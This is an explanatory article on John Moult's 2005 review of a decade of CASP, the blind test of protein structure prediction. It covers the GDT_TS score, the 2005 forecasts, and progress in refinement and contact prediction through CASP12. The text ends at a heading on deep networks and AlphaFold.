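# John Moult's 2005 review "A decade of CASP" and its forecast for protein structure prediction

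## What is CASP, and how does it score a predicted protein structure?

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a blind test of computer methods for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Research groups from many countries have taken part every two years since 1994. John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland who founded CASP with Krzysztof Fidelis, reviewed its first ten years in "A decade of CASP: progress, bottlenecks and prognosis in protein structure prediction" (2005). At that time, predicted structures came close to experimental ones only in the easiest cases. In the 2020 round, DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 matched the experimental structures for most of the proteins in the test.

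### From sequence to structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that a cell links together in an order encoded by its DNA. That order is the protein's sequence, and each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. The chain folds up almost as soon as the cell has made it, and the resulting positions of its atoms are the protein's structure. The structure determines what the protein can bind to, and therefore what it does in the body. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (Saplakoglu, 2024) recounts how the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded proteins with chemicals in the 1950s and saw them fold back into their correct shapes unaided. The sequence therefore seemed to contain all the information needed to determine the structure, so it should in principle be possible to calculate one from the other. Biologists call this the protein folding problem.

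The practical interest in predicting protein structures is largely medical. Misfolded proteins can cause diseases such as Parkinson's, and the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) says accurate prediction would help develop medicines, among other uses.

A protein's structure is harder to find than its sequence, which can be read directly from its gene using the genetic code. In X-ray crystallography, the main method for finding structures, researchers grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work out the atoms' positions from how the rays scatter. Max Perutz and John Kendrew needed more than two decades to get the first structures this way, those of haemoglobin and myoglobin. Even later, a doctoral student might spend four years or more on a single protein. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, opened in 1971 with seven entries and held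 747 in 1992, by Saplakoglu's count, while the number of known proteins has since reached a couple of hundred million. David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington and one of CASP's most successful participants, told O'Neill (2005), in *Prices for Ingenuity*, that experiment "cannot keep up with the explosion of DNA sequences".

### Why Moult wanted a blind test

Moult trained as a crystallographer, earning his doctorate at Oxford in 1970, before he moved into computation. Researchers in his new field regularly published claims to have solved the folding problem or part of it. He told Saplakoglu that the work was less rigorous than he was used to, but he did not blame dishonesty. Someone who models proteins on a computer works in a "virtual world" and can change its rules when the results come out wrong.

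Most published tests used proteins whose structures the modellers already knew, which Baker compared to predicting "yesterday's weather". With enough effort and ingenuity, a modeller can adjust a program's parameters until it gives the known answer, without capturing anything true about how proteins fold. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) calls this practice "postdiction" and applies the term to some of the successes of the early 1990s.

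Journal referees had no good way to catch misleading claims. Moult told O'Neill that he had started the experiment because of the "clear inadequacy" of peer review in this field, and because cheap electronic communication had made new ways of working possible. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that misleading claims had reached print at a much higher rate than in most other disciplines, and that twelve years of CASP had reduced them but not eliminated them. They offer no count, so this is the organisers' own impression. Baker, who entered CASP as a competitor, gave much the same diagnosis.

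For the first round, Moult, Fidelis and two colleagues, Jan Pedersen and Richard Judson, asked laboratories for structures that were nearly finished or still private, and got information on 33 proteins. Some laboratories did not finish in time and others published too early. In the end, predictors sent in models for 24 of the proteins. Thirty-five teams took part between March and October 1994 and met that December at the Asilomar conference centre in California to go through the results. "Plenty went wrong with these predictions", Moult, Pedersen and colleagues (1995) wrote in *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods*, and they thought this was the main value of the exercise. They also warned against using one round to condemn or exalt any particular group. Some teams had predicted only one protein, and several prominent researchers in the hardest category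 had not taken part.

### How a round runs

The procedure has changed in its details since then but not in its outline. Moult and colleagues set it out for the 2006 round, which closely followed the earlier ones:

1. Experimental laboratories tell the organisers about structures that they have solved, or soon will, and have not yet made public. The organisers release only the sequences. Each such protein is a target.
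2. Prediction teams send in their models before the structure comes out. A team may submit up to five per target and must mark one as its best. In 2006 human teams usually had three weeks, and automatic servers, which work without human help, had 48 hours.
3. Once the experimental structures are available, CASP's Prediction Center compares every model with them numerically.
4. Independent assessors judge what the numbers mean. They do not know which team produced which model until they have presented their findings to the organisers and to one another. A conference and a special issue of the journal *Proteins* follow.

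The experiment depends on step 2, because a prediction is worthless as evidence if the structure leaks early. Leaks were a particular problem in 2004. In 2006 the organisers cancelled four targets because of leaks. Step 4 is meant to keep the organisers' preferences out of the verdict. Assessors also may not compete in the part of the experiment they judge, a policy that the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) page still states.

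Many proteins consist of two or more domains, parts of the chain that each fold into a compact unit. One domain may resemble a known structure while another does not, so the assessors usually score them as separate targets. The assessors can see the domain boundaries in the experimental structure, but the predictors must guess them from the sequence.

CASP6, the latest round when the review was written, took place in 2004. In that round, more than 200 teams submitted over 30,000 predictions on 90 domains, according to O'Neill.

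### Templates, alignment and refinement

Proteins that descend from a common ancestor keep much the same fold, meaning the overall course of the chain, even after their sequences have become very different. If the Protein Data Bank holds the structure of a relative of the target, a predictor can use comparative modelling, which means copying that structure as a template and adjusting the copy to fit the target.

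The predictor first finds the template, then aligns the target with it by deciding which residue of the target corresponds to which residue of the template. Neighbouring residues sit about 3.8 ångströms apart along the chain (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), so if the alignment is off by one position over some stretch, every residue in that stretch is placed roughly that far from its correct position. Alignment mistakes are rare between similar sequences and become common as similarity falls. Some residues of the target, typically those in surface loops, have no counterpart in the template, so the predictor has to build them some other way or take them from a second template.

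Related proteins do not have identical backbones, so even correctly aligned parts of a model can be a few ångströms out. Refinement is meant to remove that error by moving the model closer to the true structure, down to individual atoms. In the first CASP, methods that adjusted a model to lower its computed energy "only seemed to make errors worse", in the words of Lupas and colleagues.

When there is no usable template, predictors have to use template-free modelling. The program generates possible shapes for the chain and picks the most plausible, using general knowledge of how residues interact. There are so many possible shapes that, as the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969, a protein trying each in turn would take impossibly long to fold.

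The target categories of 2004 follow from this. Kryshtafovych, Venclovas and colleagues (2005), in *Progress Over the First Decade of CASP Experiments*, the paper that holds most of the measurements behind the ten-year record (the CASP6 progress paper, for short), list them in roughly this order, from easiest to hardest:

| Category | What the Protein Data Bank offers |
|---|---|
| Comparative modelling, easy | A template that BLAST, a standard sequence search program, can find |
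| Comparative modelling, hard | A template that a BLAST search misses |
| Fold recognition, homologous | A similar structure that shares a distant ancestor with the target |
| Fold recognition, analogous | A similar structure with no sign of common ancestry |
| New folds | No known structure with the same fold |

The categories have no sharp boundaries. An analogous structure is usually too poor a template to model from, so the CASP6 progress paper groups targets that have only analogous structures with the new folds when it measures template-free methods. Together they make up 25 domains for 2004. Comparative modelling was the larger category, and *Assessment of predictions submitted for the CASP6 comparative modeling category* (2005) covers 43 targets.

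To compare results across the years, Kryshtafovych and colleagues placed targets on a continuous scale of difficulty. They compared each target with the most similar known structure and ranked the targets twice, once by how much of the two structures could be superimposed and once by the percentage of identical residues in the matching parts. A target's difficulty is the average of its two ranks. None of the 15 alternatives they tried tracked the quality of the best models better. The scale leaves out how many related sequences were available to predictors, which matters for interpreting progress because the sequence databases grew throughout the decade.

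### The score

CASP's main measure of a model is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. It uses one atom per residue, the alpha carbon, which lies on the backbone of the chain. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and counts how many alpha carbons fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. If the target has $L$ residues and $N_d$ of them lie within $d$ ångströms, then

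$$\mathrm{GDT\_TS} = \frac{100}{L} \cdot \frac{N_1 + N_2 + N_4 + N_8}{4}$$

If a model of a 100-residue protein places 40 residues within 1 ångström of their experimental positions, 60 within 2, 80 within 4 and all 100 within 8, its score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 100) / 4 = 70. A residue placed within 1 ångström counts at all four thresholds, while one that is 6 ångströms off counts only at the 8-ångström threshold.

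The count depends on how the model is laid over the experimental structure. The program therefore starts from every run of three, five and seven consecutive residues, fits the two structures on that short piece, and keeps adding residues that fall within the threshold until the set stops changing. It does this separately for each threshold and keeps the largest set it finds, so the four counts may come from four different superpositions.

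The more familiar measure in structural biology is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared error over all residues. It can mislead badly for rough models. Suppose a model has 70 of its 100 residues almost exactly right and the other 30, a misplaced tail, 20 ångströms away. With the good part laid over the true structure, the RMSD is about 11 ångströms, which suggests that the whole model is wrong. GDT_TS is 70 at every threshold, and so 70 overall. The model in the first example also scored 70, but its errors were spread along the chain, so a reader cannot tell the two kinds of model apart from the score alone.

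The four thresholds also let one scale cover very different models. When there is a close template, nearly every residue falls within 8 ångströms, so models differ mostly at the 1 and 2 ångström thresholds. For new folds, hardly any residues meet the tight thresholds, so models differ mostly at the loose ones. The score is less reliable for new folds, and assessors have sometimes looked at the models and preferred one that GDT_TS did not rank first. The score also does not measure side chains, the parts of each residue that stick out from the backbone and often do the chemical work.

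A second measure scores only alignment. It counts a residue as correctly aligned if its alpha carbon lies within 3.8 ångströms of its true position and no other residue's true position is nearer.

### What 30, 60 and 90 mean

Lupas and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, give a rough guide to the scores. A model that scores around 20 is largely random. At around 50 the overall course of the chain is right, and at around 70 the local arrangement is right as well. Above 80, more of the details are right as the score rises.

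A model that scores 30 is therefore better than chance but usually has the wrong overall shape, perhaps with some correct segments. At 60 the fold is normally right, so a biologist could identify the protein's family of shapes but could not rely on the position of any one atom. At 90 the backbone is about as good as an experimental one. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, equate that score with an RMSD of about 1.5 ångströms. The exact cut-off for experimental quality is a convention. Kryshtafovych and colleagues set it at 90 and Lupas and colleagues at 95, while *Modeling SARS-CoV-2 proteins in the CASP-commons experiment* describes a model scoring 87 as "competitive with experiment".

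Even a flawless method should not be expected to score 100, because the experimental structure used for comparison has errors of its own. In the core of a good X-ray structure these are small, typically a few tenths of an ångström, and have little effect on the score because the tightest threshold is 1 ångström. Poorer data bring larger errors. Protein molecules in a crystal also press against their neighbours, which can push surface loops into positions they would not take in solution, so a model with the loops in their natural positions loses points. The CASP6 progress paper notes that modellers sometimes used such effects to excuse imperfect models, but by its own figures the best models of the easiest targets consistently scored above 90, which leaves limited room for the excuse. Kryshtafovych and colleagues would therefore consider the task complete when almost all models scored above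 90, however difficult the target.

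## What did Moult report in 2005, and what did he expect?

Moult's review reports substantial progress since 1994 in both comparative and template-free modelling. The quality of a comparative model still depended on how closely the target and its template were related. Template-free models remained very approximate, although for some small proteins they now had nearly the right fold. Moult named three major challenges:

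- refining comparative models until they match experimental accuracy;
- aligning a target correctly with a template that is only a distant relative;
- making template-free models more accurate, and extending the methods to larger proteins and to the parts of a comparative model that no template covers.

The measurements in the CASP6 progress paper, which Moult co-wrote, show quite different rates of progress for different kinds of target.

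### Where the scores rose

For targets in the middle of the difficulty scale, the best model's GDT_TS rose from about 30 in 1994 to about 60 in 2004. The best models usually had the wrong overall shape in 1994 and normally had the right one by 2004. Kryshtafovych and colleagues fitted a trend line to each round's results, and each line lay above the previous one. They also averaged the six best models from different teams and found a similar rise, so the improvement did not depend on one exceptional group. The rise from 2002 to 2004 was smaller on this average.

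For easy targets, where a template shared half or more of the target's residues, GDT_TS hardly rose in ten years. It had little room to rise, since the best of these models already scored above 90. The assessors of comparative modelling in 2004 therefore introduced a stricter version of the score, with thresholds of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 ångströms, which showed a slight improvement over 2002. Automatic servers made more progress on these targets. Their share of the six best models roughly doubled between 2002 and 2004, to about 20%. This mattered because biologists who want models of thousands of proteins can only use servers.

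Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not determine how much of the ten-year rise came from better methods and how much from the growing databases, though they pointed out that predictors had needed sophisticated new methods to use the extra data.

### What a template could supply

To separate alignment mistakes from gaps in the template, Kryshtafovych and colleagues superimposed each target's experimental structure on its best template and calculated the largest number of residues that could be aligned. They then compared this limit with what predictors had achieved.

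In every round, when target and template shared more than 30% of their residues, most of the best models had every alignable residue in the right place. Alignment was worse for more distant relatives, but it had improved steadily, and by 2004 the best models of mid-difficulty targets were typically within 20% of the limit set by how much of the target could be aligned. That limit was low, however, because up to 40% of such a target could not be aligned with the best template.

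If a target has 100 residues and 60 have a counterpart in the template, a predictor who copies those 60 perfectly but places the other 40 more than 8 ångströms from their true positions scores 60. In practice the score would be lower, because related backbones differ. Better alignment could not bring the score for such a target near 90, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that "a different sort of progress will be required from now on".

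To find out whether predictors were getting beyond a single template, by filling its gaps or by refinement, Kryshtafovych and colleagues compared errors residue by residue:

$$\Delta\Delta_i = \Delta_i(\text{model}) - \Delta_i(\text{template})$$

Here $\Delta_i(\text{model})$ is the distance between residue $i$ in the model and its true position, and $\Delta_i(\text{template})$ is what that distance would have been if the predictor had copied the best template with a correct alignment. A negative value means the predictor did better than copying.

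In one domain of target T199, the best model was more accurate than the template in two stretches, residues 34 to 50 and residues 80 to 86. Other templates covered both stretches, so the predictors had probably combined several structures. Template-free methods produced two moderately accurate loops in target T266. In T205 they added a helix that no template contained, though it pointed in the wrong direction. For a few distantly related targets in 2004, the best model aligned more residues correctly than any single template allowed, which had not happened in earlier rounds.

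Kryshtafovych and colleagues found no general sign that predictors had refined their models by moving the copied parts closer to the true structure. Models based on close relatives already had the right alignments, so refinement was the main thing left to improve. The lack of it explains why those models' scores had barely changed since 1994.

### Models without a template

Template-free models also changed little between 2002 and 2004. The best model placed more than 40 residues within 4 ångströms for 15 of 23 domains (65%) in 2002 and 17 of 25 (68%) in 2004. On a looser test, more than 60 residues within 8 ångströms, the counts were 15 of 17 (88%) and 18 of 21 (86%). These differences are too small to be meaningful with so few domains.

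People who looked at the models thought there had been more progress than that. Kryshtafovych and colleagues list five targets with very impressive-looking models. Several contained a lot of beta sheet, in which strands from different parts of the chain lie side by side, and predictors in earlier rounds had often modelled such proteins badly. It is hard to know how much weight to give these impressions. In the highest-GDT_TS model of T201, one of the five, every strand of the sheet lay over a strand of the real protein, but the strands were in the wrong order. People can miss that sort of error whether they rely on a numerical score or a quick look at the model.

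There was better evidence that success was becoming less dependent on luck. When 200 teams predict the structures of a couple of dozen domains, some will do well by chance. Kryshtafovych and colleagues therefore counted how often each group had a model among the six best for a domain, and compared the counts with a random draw weighted by the number of models each group had submitted. Two or three such placings were weak evidence of skill. Five groups had six or more in 2002, and eight did in 2004. The top group's count fell from 16 to 13 between those rounds, so competence seems to have spread to more groups without the leaders pulling further ahead.

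None of this helped much with large proteins. Their models were still generally very poor, partly because predictors could not reliably guess the domain boundaries.

### Why refinement came first

The CASP6 progress paper argues that Moult's three challenges have a common cause, since each depends on details that only an atomic model contains.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues thought fully accurate alignments would probably have to wait for all-atom refinement, because choosing between similar alignments can depend on how the side chains pack. Suppose two possible alignments of a helix differ by one residue. Both put the helix in the same place, but they turn different side chains towards the protein's core. In the correct alignment those side chains fit together closely, and in the wrong one they collide or leave gaps. An approximate model can't show this difference because its side chains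 aren't properly placed.

Atomic detail also matters for choosing among candidate models. Modellers reported that for small proteins their programs often generated an accurate model somewhere in a large set, but that they had no reliable way to pick it out. A protein's natural structure is normally the one with the lowest free energy, so in principle a predictor could compute each candidate's energy and choose the lowest. But that energy depends on interactions between atoms, so Moult thought a predictor would probably have to refine every candidate to atomic resolution before comparing them.

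Backbone errors also made side chains and loops less accurate. A side chain cannot be in the right position if its backbone is wrong, and a loop built onto a slightly misplaced framework is misplaced too.

*Progress in Modeling of Protein Structures and Interactions* (Schueler-Furman, Wang and colleagues, 2005), a review by Baker's group and a former member, helps explain why refinement was so hard. They computed the energy of many candidate structures for a protein and plotted it against each candidate's distance from the true structure. The energy dropped steeply near the right answer, but only within about 2 ångströms of it. Further out, the natural packing of the side chains is completely lost, and a displacement of even 1 ångström can push atoms into one another and raise the energy sharply. A model that is 4 ångströms off may be nearly right, but its energy gives hardly any indication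 of which way to move it.

Refinement thus worked best on models that were already good, although predictors needed it most for weaker ones. In *Progress and Challenges in High-Resolution Refinement of Protein Structure Models* (2005), Misura and Baker described refinement as a basic test of both the energy function and the search method. They considered its success so far to be limited in both comparative and template-free modelling.

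### Another decade

In the CASP6 progress paper, Kryshtafovych and colleagues saw "a long way to go" before almost all models would score above 90, their test of completion. They noted that scores had roughly doubled from the first CASP to the sixth, and forecast that another decade of progress at this level would result in excellent models.

The paper does not attach a number to "excellent". A second doubling is impossible on a scale that ends at 100, so the natural reading is a straight line. The best mid-difficulty models had gained 30 points in ten years, and another 30 would give

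$$60 + 10 \times \frac{60 - 30}{10} = 90$$

in 2014, a level that the best models did not in fact reach by then.

The forecast covered only difficult comparative modelling and homologous fold recognition, meaning targets with a distant relative of known structure. It did not cover new folds or large proteins. Even if the forecast had come true on schedule, the field would not have met the paper's own criterion for completion.

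The same paper also contained reasons to doubt that progress would continue at a steady rate. The gain in alignment between 2002 and 2004, measured against what the best template allowed, was the smallest between any two successive rounds. The second 30 points, from 60 to 90, also differ from the first. Finding the right template and aligning it well can get a model to 60. To score 90, a model with every residue within 4 ångströms still needs something like 95% of them within 2 ångströms and 65% within 1, and an unrefined copy of a distant relative will not be that accurate. Kryshtafovych and colleagues made a similar point when they called for a different sort of progress. Their forecast is best read as describing what would follow if the rate held, and they gave no probability that it would.

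Moult was more guarded when O'Neill asked him in 2005 how far off reliable prediction was. He replied, "I always say five years", and added that he had been saying so for about 20 years. His serious answer was that models based on templates with more than about 30% sequence identity could "quickly become competitive with experiment" if the field could find effective refinement methods. But work on refinement had only just begun to make progress, so he found it "hard to call".

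The progress paper's ten-year extrapolation concerned distant relatives, where scores had been rising steadily. Moult's forecast was about close relatives, where the alignments were right but scores had been flat for a decade, and further progress depended on one missing technique. He had no trend to extrapolate, which may be why he would not give a date.

### Did the Protein Data Bank already hold enough templates?

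Zhang and Skolnick were more optimistic. In January 2005 they argued in *The protein structure prediction problem could be solved using the current PDB* that the supply of templates was no longer the problem, at least for single-domain proteins. New folds had fallen from 27% of newly solved structures in 1995 to 5% in 2001.

They tested the idea on 1,489 single-domain proteins of 41 to 200 residues. For each protein, they searched a library of 3,575 known structures for the best match, excluding any that shared more than 25% of its residues. They always found a similar fold. The matches covered 82% of the protein on average, with an RMSD of 2.5 ångströms over that part. Their program TASSER then cut the matching structures into fragments, rearranged them and built the missing pieces. The best of the five complete models for each protein had an average RMSD of 2.25 ångströms, and for 97% of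 the proteins it was below 4 ångströms. Even the six "new folds" they took from the 2002 CASP round had partial matches in the library, from which TASSER built models with an average RMSD of about 2.9 ångströms.

Zhang and Skolnick found the matches by comparing the known structure of each test protein with the library. A predictor cannot do this, because the structure is not yet known. They acknowledged this and claimed only that the problem could be solved "in principle". Their own threading program, which has to work from the sequence, identified at least one correct fold for about 90% of proteins but aligned only about 62% correctly. Roughly two-thirds had a final model within 6.5 ångströms, a far looser standard.

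So their result supports Moult's second challenge more than it contradicts him. The average sequence identity between a protein and its best match was 13%, too low for anyone to align the sequences reliably. If Zhang and Skolnick were right, much of what CASP treated as template-free modelling was an alignment problem, and better alignment would solve more of it than the CASP categories suggested. However, their test excluded proteins with several domains, so it had no bearing on the poor results for large proteins.

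Their claim about refinement is weaker. TASSER reduced the average error in the matched regions from 2.5 to 1.9 ångströms, and they suggested that the barrier to refinement seen in the 2002 round had been overcome. But the templates that guided the program had been chosen and aligned using the known structures. In the blind test of 2004, where predictors didn't have those structures, the analysis of the best models found no such general improvement.

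### Target T281

Baker's group had a blind result to point to. Target T281 in the 2004 round was a protein from the heat-loving bacterium *Thermus thermophilus*, and the group predicted its structure without a template, using its program Rosetta. The program worked in two stages:

1. It searched quickly through rough models of the chain, in which short segments switch between the local shapes that their sequences favour. The energy function at this stage mainly rewards burying water-repelling residues, and it ignores atomic detail.
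2. It then represented every atom. It repeatedly nudged the backbone at random, chose the best arrangement of side chains for the new position, and adjusted everything to the nearest energy minimum before deciding whether to keep the change.

The model of T281 had an RMSD of 2.2 ångströms after the first stage. The second stage reduced it to 1.6 according to Schueler-Furman and colleagues, or 1.5 according to the Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction*. Either figure is close to the accuracy of a model that scores 90. Some side chains in the core were also packed correctly. T281 resembled a known structure, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues singled out the best model as substantially more accurate than that structure would have been as a template.

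This showed refinement working in a blind test on a template-free model, where it ought to have been hardest, but for only one target. The starting model happened to be about 2 ångströms from the true structure, roughly as close as a model must be for lower energy to indicate greater accuracy, and few template-free models got that close.

In September 2005, Bradley, Misura and Baker reported a larger test of the approach in *Toward High-Resolution de Novo Structure Prediction for Small Proteins*. It produced fairly high-resolution predictions for about a third of the 17 proteins, according to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which funded Baker's work. Baker told O'Neill that the proteins were very small, with fewer than 85 residues, and that a few years earlier the success rate would have been zero. Other scientists had already solved all 17 structures, so this was not the kind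 of blind test that Baker thought necessary.

His group concluded from these results that the main obstacle was searching through possible structures. In their calculations the true structure almost always had a lower energy than any of the predicted ones. The energy function could therefore be used to identify the true structure, but the program failed because it never generated that structure. Faster computers would help with the search. For example, Schueler-Furman and colleagues described a calculation of how two proteins fit together that took 15 processor-days in 2005 and would have taken about a year of processor time on a 1995 machine.

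The CASP6 progress paper, by contrast, blamed the difficulty of choosing among models on the lack of a reliable scoring function. Baker's group agreed that energies computed from rough models could not reliably identify the true structure, and claimed success only for models that included every atom. The two groups disagreed mainly about how near a solution was. Schueler-Furman and colleagues thought accurate modelling now "appears to be an achievable goal", but conceded that the problem of folding a protein from its sequence alone was "far from solved". They listed the high-resolution refinement of comparative models, where the starting template can already be within 3 ångströms of the correct structure, as the first remaining challenge.

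## What happened to the obstacles between 2005 and 2018?

Two years before the date implied by the 2005 forecast, the best models of distantly related targets were still far short of a GDT_TS of 90. Kryshtafovych and colleagues compared the 2012 round, CASP10, with CASP5 ten years earlier and found that overall backbone accuracy had hardly changed. They also detected no recent improvement in template-free modelling. Predictors had made real progress only on the parts of a protein that they could not copy from a template.

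### Better than the best template

Progress was already visible at CASP7 in 2006, where most of the best models were more accurate than anything a predictor could have built from the single closest known structure. The margin was usually small, but Moult and colleagues counted seven models that beat the best template by more than about 10% in GDT_TS, compared with four in 2004 and none in 2002.

Much of the gain came from combining templates. Zhang (2008), in *Progress and challenges in protein structure prediction*, explains that a distance between two residues is more reliable when several templates agree on it than when it comes from a single template. In CASP7, his program I-TASSER produced a first model closer to the true structure than its best starting template in 86 of 105 cases. Over the residues the template covered, the average error fell from 4.9 to 3.8 ångströms. The program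 had to find its templates from the sequence, so it often missed the best ones in the Protein Data Bank.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues gave two reasons why overall scores had nevertheless stayed flat. One was that larger databases made the best template harder to choose. If the archive holds twenty relatives of a target instead of two, the closest one is probably more similar to it, so the target counts as easier on CASP's difficulty scale. But the predictor still has to pick out that relative using only the sequence. This helps explain the flat scores but is a poor excuse for them, because choosing the template is part of the prediction.

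The other reason was that the targets had become harder. Experimental laboratories had moved on to larger and more irregular proteins, with more domains and subunits and less standard versions of known folds. The difficulty scale doesn't capture most of this, so a score of 60 may have taken more skill in 2012 than in 2002. Allowing for this change, the organisers still saw steady progress. This is a better explanation, but it doesn't make the forecast right, because harder targets would have had to lower scores by something like 30 points to hide progress at the earlier rate.

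For template-free models, the stall was clear much earlier. Moult and colleagues wrote after CASP7 that the new methods "seem to have run out of steam for the moment", though they noted that small gains are hard to see with so few targets. Proteins of more than 150 residues were still a challenge in 2008. According to Zhang, Rosetta's all-atom procedure took about 150 processor-days even for a protein of under 100 residues.

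### Refinement: large gains for a few proteins, small ones for most

In 2007 Baker's group published the best evidence so far that refinement could work on models built from distant relatives, in *High-resolution structure prediction and the crystallographic phase problem* (Qian, Raman and colleagues). Their method refines many models of the same protein with Rosetta's all-atom energy, then identifies the stretches where the refined models disagree. Those stretches are the most likely to be wrong, because models that reach the correct local shape tend to keep it, while incorrect models differ from one another. The program rebuilds the doubtful stretches from fragments, refines everything again and repeats the cycle with a varied set of low-energy models.

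The group used this method for 26 blind targets in CASP7, each with fewer than 200 residues and less than 30% sequence identity to any known structure. For 18 of them, at least one of the five submitted models was closer to the experimental structure than the best template was. In seven cases the improvement was large, between 7 and 15 points on GDT_HA, a stricter version of GDT_TS with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. Qian and colleagues scored these seven only over the residues that the template covered, so the gain did not come from modelling residues missing from the template. However, they picked the best of the five models in hindsight, which raised the measured gain.

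They also tested whether the models could help solve crystal structures from X-ray data. An X-ray experiment records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction but does not record the phases of the scattered waves, which are needed to compute the atoms' positions. A sufficiently accurate model can supply approximate phases. Three of the four refined models that they could test this way worked significantly better than the best template. The group's only template-free CASP7 model accurate enough for this was of target T0283, a protein of 112 residues. Starting from that model, standard software traced the whole chain to within 0.13 ångströms of the structure that the crystallographers had solved with experimental phases.

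Qian and colleagues still saw the search as the main obstacle for Rosetta. In molecular dynamics, which calculates the forces between atoms and moves them in tiny time steps, the energy function was a serious problem too. In a test Zhang describes, researchers simulated true and incorrect structures for two nanoseconds, and none of the true structures ended with the lowest energy. A longer search can make a model worse when the energy function favors incorrect structures.

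The CASP organisers tried out refinement after CASP6 on seven targets whose structures were already public, and made it a regular blind category at CASP8 in 2008. Teams receive one of the best models submitted for a target and try to improve it. According to Adiyaman and McGuffin's *Methods for the Refinement of Protein Structure 3D Models* (2019), the refined models at CASP9 in 2010 scored lower overall than the starting models. Shaw's group simulated each target for 100 microseconds, and its models drifted away from the true structure.

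The first sustained gains came at CASP10, from restrained molecular dynamics. Michael Feig's group tied the alpha carbons loosely to their starting positions, ran shorter simulations with an improved energy function, and averaged the resulting structures. The restraints must be weak enough to let the model improve but strong enough to stop it drifting, and weaker ones have often worked better. Refining a single model took 75,000 core-hours, or 12 days on 256 processor cores.

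At CASP11 most groups improved more than half of their targets, and CASP12 brought further progress. The individual gains were usually small. Adiyaman and McGuffin illustrate a CASP13 example in which refinement raised GDT_HA from 41.9 to 44.6. Staff at Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins, noted that many of the winning refinement models at CASP10 were barely better than the starting model. Foldit's players had produced much better models, but the team could not identify them.

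Refinement gains of a few points would not raise a model's score from 60 to 90. CASP's refinement category may understate what refinement could do, because many of the starting models had already been refined once. But Adiyaman and McGuffin wrote in 2019 that refinement had not yet been consistent in any CASP round, and that it was still difficult both to generate better models and to recognise them.

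### How related sequences show which residues touch

Contact prediction, which was not among the three challenges Moult had named, ended the stall in template-free modelling. This means predicting from sequences which residues lie close together in the folded protein. CASP counts two residues as in contact if their beta carbons, the first atoms of their side chains, are within 8 ångströms. The most useful contacts are long-range ones, between residues at least 24 places apart in the sequence, because they show how distant parts of the chain come together.

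The evidence comes from evolution. Suppose residue 20 is negatively charged, residue 75 is positively charged, and the two attract each other across the folded protein. If a mutation makes residue 20 positive, the two now repel and the protein becomes less stable. A second mutation that makes residue 75 negative restores the attraction. Among the protein's relatives, then, some will have the original pair and some the swapped pair, but few will have two like charges. A predictor can look for such patterns without knowing any structure:

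1. Collect as many related sequences as possible and align them, so that each column holds the corresponding residue from every relative.
2. Find pairs of columns in which the amino acids tend to change together.
3. Remove indirect correlations. If residue 20 touches residue 50, and residue 50 touches residue 75, then 20 and 75 may vary together without touching.
4. Rank the remaining pairs by strength, treat the strongest as contacts, and search for a shape of the chain that brings them together.

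Researchers had tried this since at least 1994, mostly by examining one pair of columns at a time, which leaves the indirect correlations in. Later methods, among them direct coupling analysis, fit one statistical model to all the columns at once. It gives the probability of a sequence $a_1, \dots, a_L$ as

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_L) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\sum_i h_i(a_i) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\right)$$

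Here $h_i$ describes which amino acids are common at position $i$, $J_{ij}$ describes which combinations are favoured at positions $i$ and $j$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, strong couplings between 20 and 50 and between 50 and 75 account for the correlation between 20 and 75, so the fitted $J_{20,75}$ can be close to zero.

The model needs many sequences because it has so many unknowns. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions, and each pair has 20 × 20 possible combinations of amino acids, which makes almost two million couplings. Most pairs don't touch, so the methods can push most couplings towards zero and work with far fewer than two million sequences, but a few dozen are not enough. Close relatives also add little, because they inherited most of the same residues from a recent common ancestor.

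### Contact prediction in CASP, 2004 to 2016

In 2004, most predicted contacts were wrong. Graña, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *CASP6 Assessment of Contact Prediction*, compared each group's most confident long-range contacts on 11 new-fold domains, taking one prediction for every five residues. The three best groups averaged 16% to 23% correct. This was six to eight times better than chance, and more accurate than the contacts in the three-dimensional models that structure prediction servers built for the same domains.

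An accuracy of 20% was still too low to fold a protein. Graña and colleagues cite an estimate that one correct contact for every seven residues might be enough for a rough model of a small protein, or about 14 correct contacts for 100 residues. At 20% accuracy, the 20 most confident predictions would include four correct contacts and 16 false ones, which would pull the chain into the wrong shape.

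Moult and colleagues saw "little sign of progress" in contact prediction at CASP7. They kept the category because some predictors were convinced it would eventually make a major contribution. After CASP10, the organisers described the new contact methods as promising but without any impact yet. But CASP10 had not really tested them. *Evaluation of residue-residue contact prediction in CASP10* notes that the latest direct coupling methods were absent, probably because none of the 114 targets had enough known relatives.

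At CASP11 in 2014, Baker's group used correlated mutations to predict a structure accurately without a template, according to *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker*. Such successes were rare. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that the best precision for long-range contacts at CASP11 was 26.7%, not much above the figure for 2004, although the targets were different.

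Two years later, at CASP12, contact prediction improved the models more widely. Buchan and Jones (2017) report in *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12* that MetaPSICOV2 averaged 43% precision over 35 template-free domains. The server used a neural network to combine correlated mutations with other information about the sequence. Buchan and Jones warned that limitations in the assessment may have made their method look better than it was. But the structural models had also improved substantially, and *DeepConPred2* attributes this mainly to better contact prediction.

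### Deep networks and the first AlphaFold

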